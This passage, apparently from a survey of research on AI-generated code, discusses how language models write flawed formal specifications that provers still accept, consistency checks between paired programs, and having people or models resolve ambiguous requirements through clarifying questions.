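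The same problem can make a formal proof misleading. *Verus-SpecGym* includes a task in which two numbers must have no common factor above 1. GPT-5.3 Codex's specification required only that the numbers not both be even, so it accepted 3 and 6. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) studied 110 programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in prover, and reports cases where the prover accepted a program whose postcondition was weak or wrong. Tests with known answers exposed these faults because the tests were not derived from the postcondition.

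Better models can still write incorrect specifications. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models requirements together with incorrect C programs. Only a third to a half of the specifications with valid syntax were correct. GPT-5.5 wrote many more syntactically valid specifications than the other two models, but its final share of correct ones was only slightly higher. The study judged each specification separately, so it does not show how often two models would write the same incorrect specification.

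Dai and colleagues try to make shared mistakes less likely by changing the task. Their tool prompts a model to write both the original program and a related one, such as a program that recovers the input from the output, then checks whether the two are consistent. The second program usually needs a different algorithm, so it is less likely to contain a matching mistake. This method raised the probability of selecting a correct program by 16% over methods such as generated tests. It probably helps less with a misread requirement, because a model that misreads the rule as counting total failures can repeat that error in the second program.

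### Questions for a person

When readings differ, someone who knows what the system is for has to choose, and that takes time. An and colleagues had people correct the rules that Amazon's service had derived from an airline's refund policy. One sentence in the policy offered refunds for delays of at least five hours but didn't make clear whether passengers who still travelled could claim. The corrections took several person-hours. On 62 test items, wrong approvals fell from two to none, and correct approvals rose from 11 to 20. The improvement may be smaller on new questions, because the people correcting the rules had access to about two-thirds of the test items.

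An automated version of Shashank's method certified seven requirements for the gift card request and generated 24 questions for a person to answer. Shashank did not measure how long people took to answer such questions. A person who receives too many may start approving the suggested answers without thinking, which would defeat the purpose of the questions.

For short requests, telling a model to ask questions before it writes any code may work better than the formal method. Shashank tried both on programming problems that other researchers had deliberately made ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete. The formal method asked a question backed by a solver's result on 34 of the 53 altered problems it managed to review. The same model without any tools asked about roughly 56 of 60, and raised a question on only one of 20 unaltered problems. However, the solver could often attach a specific input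 to the question, which made it easier to answer than a general warning that the requirement is unclear.
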